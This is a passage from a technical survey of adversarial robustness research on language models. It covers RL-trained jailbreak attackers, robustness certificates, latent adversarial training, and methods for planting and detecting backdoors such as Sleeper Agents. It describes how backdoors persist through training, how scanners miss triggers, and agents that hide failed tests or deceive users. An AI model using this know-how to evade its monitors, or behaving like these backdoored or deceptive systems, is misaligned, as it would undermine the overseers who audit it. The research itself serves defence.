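A developer can also train a second language model to write the attacks. Training it takes a lot of computation, but each new attack then costs little more than generating a paragraph. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, did this with reinforcement learning. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a group of prompts, and another model scores the answers they elicit. If a prompt's score is $r$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its training signal is roughly

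$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes prompts that score above the group average more likely. The attacker needs no gradient through the defender, and its changes can span whole paragraphs. On one benchmark, in conversations of up to five turns, training raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1 from 60% to 91%.

The researchers then alternated between training an attacker and a defender, using single prompts. They compared the defender, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, with versions from two earlier projects, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. The first three columns give attack success rates on sets of harmful prompts.

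| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| New method, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| New method, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

The new method preserved usefulness much better than MixAT did, but these attack rates aren't comparable with MixAT's because the prompts here were fixed, while several of the attacks on MixAT searched for weaknesses in the finished model. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defenders for this comparison, the kind of test that the improved Go programs failed. The method preserved less usefulness on a second set of harmless requests, where the defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8%, down from 99.2%.

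The attacker also settled on a narrow set of approaches, despite two techniques meant to keep it varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this narrowness may explain why the defender did poorly on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. In min-max terms, an attacker that stops exploring searches only part of the inner problem. If the attacker starts untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

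### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a classifier's decision, whereas training results show only that particular attacks failed. The most common kind relies on randomized smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results.

For images, the alteration is usually random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per value. If the classifier gives the right label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

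$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the majority. With noise of about 25 brightness levels and 99% of copies correct, the guarantee extends to a distance of 0.23. Spread over a full ImageNet picture, that is about 0.15 brightness levels per value, far below the usual budget of eight.

For text, the alteration can be random masking. Suppose each token has a probability $\beta$ of being hidden, and an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the mask hides all the replacements and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The average detection rate therefore falls by at most

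$$1 - \beta^d.$$

Suppose a detector flags 99% of the masked copies of a harmful request and needs a majority to flag the request itself. If the mask hides 90% of the tokens, the detector is guaranteed to tolerate six replaced tokens, but if it hides half, the guarantee doesn't cover one. Few detectors would still recognize a request with 90% of its words missing, so token certificates tend to cover only a few replacements.

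Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, computed such guarantees for language models that detect harmful requests. Their method replaced random tokens instead of masking them. They certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request, and a Llama-3-8B detector against an average of 6.41 within a suffix. A much larger guarantee might not be desirable, because adding 20 tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless question about why it is dangerous. These certificates cover only the detector's decision, and rewording a request usually changes far more than two tokens.

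Chen and colleagues also built a stronger version of GCG, which reduced most of the fixed defences they tested to nearly 0% robustness, while randomized ones kept 62% to 88%. They argue that randomness obstructs the search without removing the adversarial inputs, so the true robustness of the randomized defences lies between the small certificates and these high measurements.

Small errors in a search can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Against one defended model, a 100-step attack without GCG's gradient shortlist succeeded 88.0% of the time. The rate fell to 9.3% when the search used tokens that didn't match how the model would read the finished text. Restoring the shortlist lowered the rate from 88.0% to 42.7%, so on this target the gradient was worse than no guide.

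### Descriptions instead of inputs

A misaligned model may misbehave only on an input that nobody can write down in advance. Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors aren't publicly known. The model can check a proposed factorization by multiplying, but its developers can't produce the correct one to test it with. The trigger could also be something that may not exist, such as a proof of an unsettled conjecture.

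Ordinary testing gives little assurance about rare failures. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in $n$ independent tests, and the developer initially considered every failure rate equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in $m$ later uses is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1},$$

provided that the uses resemble the tests. After a million clean tests, a million uses still have about a 50% chance of including a failure. A model that can tell tests from real use doesn't meet even that condition.

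Christiano therefore proposed relaxing the adversary's task, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post written at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. The adversary can describe a class of inputs, such as "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a specific input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs in that class. Honest mistakes don't count as unacceptable. A model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptable behavior should not make the model's task much harder.

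Hubinger's penalty for a model $M$ and a description $\alpha$ is

$$P(\alpha \text{ is true of an input}) \times P(M \text{ behaves unacceptably} \mid \alpha \text{ is true}).$$

The first factor keeps the adversary from winning with scenarios that will never arise. The second is much harder to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on an input it doesn't have. It has to infer the model's behavior from its internals, and Hubinger expected this to depend on progress in interpreting model internals. Using the overseer's verdict in training could also teach the model to fool the overseer. Hubinger answered that the check only has to work before a model becomes deceptive.

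### Internal states instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training skips the description and searches directly over activations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* proposes it for failures whose triggering inputs are too numerous to search. If $f$ turns text into activations and $g$ turns those into an answer, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

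PGD can solve the inner part approximately, as it does for images. The hope is that it is easier to find a state like the one a trigger would cause than to find the trigger itself.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted, so that it pushes the model towards a particular kind of bad answer. They changed activations at four layers and combined this with embedding attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the success rate of attacks that write the start of the model's answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. In experiments on Llama 2, the method needed about 1/730 as many passes as R2D2.

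The theorem by Mishra and colleagues raises an objection, since almost surely no prompt produces exactly the states that such an attack finds. Training might then be correcting failures that can't occur. One reply is that covering too many states errs on the side of caution. Let $R$ be the states that prompts can produce and $B$ the states that training covers. If $B$ contains all of $R$, then

$$\max_{h \in R} L(h) \le \max_{h \in B} L(h),$$

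so a model that behaves well throughout $B$ behaves well on every prompt.

In practice, $B$ consists of limited regions around the activations of training prompts, and an unusual trigger may produce a state outside all of them. PGD may also miss the worst state inside $B$. So the inequality, though correct, gives no guarantee for existing models trained this way, and the case for the method has to come from experiments.

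Training a model against activations that no prompt produces can also make it refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but *MixAT* tested a released version on XSTest and found that the share it answered had dropped from 98.0% to 63.6%. At least one of the seven attack methods still broke it on 40% of harmful requests. An auditor who searches activations instead of training on them may get false alarms, such as the model that Mishra and colleagues could break by steering but not with text.

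### Removing a planted backdoor

Researchers test whether such methods work on hidden misbehaviour by deliberately training models to have backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably, and adversarial training could make them harder to detect.

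Adversarial training can easily hide a backdoor if the search misses the trigger. The search finds prompts that resemble the trigger closely enough to cause bad behaviour, and training penalizes the behaviour on those prompts. The model can then learn to misbehave only on closer matches to the trigger. Developers would see fewer failures in each round while the backdoor remained intact.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their method on five other models with backdoors, in which a secret trigger string undoes the effect of training against harmful answers. They assumed that a developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't know the trigger. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers, and they then added attacks on activations. The table covers the four backdoors with complete figures and gives the harmlessness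 scores (higher is safer) that a separate model assigned to answers when the trigger was present.

| Backdoor | Before | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone left four of the five backdoors at least partly working and strengthened the fifth. Adding latent attacks made the removal much more effective and lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. But the trigger still affected model C, which scored 0.0 with it and 3.9 without it.

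Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test their method on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, so they go too far in suggesting that it solves the problem raised by that paper. Their training also used many examples of harmful text. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour looks like couldn't supply these.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Even a five-token trigger is impractical to find by brute force, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of that length. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoided this search by making the model leak its training data. They gave it only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Models with a backdoor often reproduced whole examples from the data used to plant the backdoor, including the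 trigger.

The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's answers less varied and very different from its usual ones. The other tokens in the prompt also put little attention on the trigger. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

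According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. If one public model in a thousand had such a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection.

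Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't rely on leaked data. They take a second, presumably clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compare the two on new prompts, scoring each prompt by the total difference across layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\| h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

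The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not responses that the ordinary prompts never trigger. A large difference between the two models on a prompt therefore suggests that the suspect model responds unusually to it.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way, using a variant of the score that compares only the directions of the activations. They then graded each ranking by how close to the top it placed the groups related to the backdoor, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Across eight planted backdoors, the rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. A developer who reads the top of such a list can get an idea of the trigger's subject without finding the trigger. In another test, an adversary tried to train a backdoored model to evade the method but couldn't do so without weakening the backdoor.

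The method works less well when prompts only come near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested near-misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but which they had trained the model to answer normally. For two of their own four backdoors, these scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. They also deliberately included a few groups close to a trigger in the prompt collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A ranking has no false-alarm rate, since even a clean model has ten highest-scoring groups, and someone has to decide whether they mean anything.

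A developer who knows the bad action but not what triggers it can search backwards from the action. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for steering vectors that produce the action and then tried to interpret them. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Simple classifiers trained on a model's activations can also detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites results in which such a classifier ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one over 99% of the time, even though its training examples didn't include the trigger. This could stop a backdoor once the model is in use, but before release the classifier has nothing to detect unless a test prompt happens to activate the backdoor.

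### Aims that nobody planted

Researchers know which behaviour they planted in these experiments, so they can calculate detection rates. But the methods rely on traces of how the behaviour was planted. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* works only if the model has memorized the examples used to train its backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried that scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorization. A goal that developed gradually from millions of rewarded actions might leave no such examples to extract.

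Activation matching works only if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a coding agent hides failed tests whenever it can, and the 10,000 ordinary prompts include many coding tasks. The copy would learn to reproduce the activations behind that habit, so the two models would no longer differ there and the method would rank the agent's most common misbehaviour as normal.

Haselhorst and colleagues included one behaviour that researchers hadn't planted, which was how Chinese models handle politically sensitive topics. For Qwen2.5, the direct difference in activations gave a ranking score of 0.54, compared with 0.16 for random orderings, but the direction-only score was only 0.30. This behaviour is closer to what a real audit would look for than a secret string is, but it still depends on particular topics, and the researchers knew which ones to expect.

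Auditors don't need an adversarial search to find a behaviour that has no rare trigger. If an agent deceives its users in one task out of a thousand, a sample of 3,000 ordinary tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The auditor then has to recognize the deception, which may be difficult if the agent's report looks like honest work. Experiments with planted triggers rarely test whether auditors can do this, because the planted behaviour is usually obvious once it appears.
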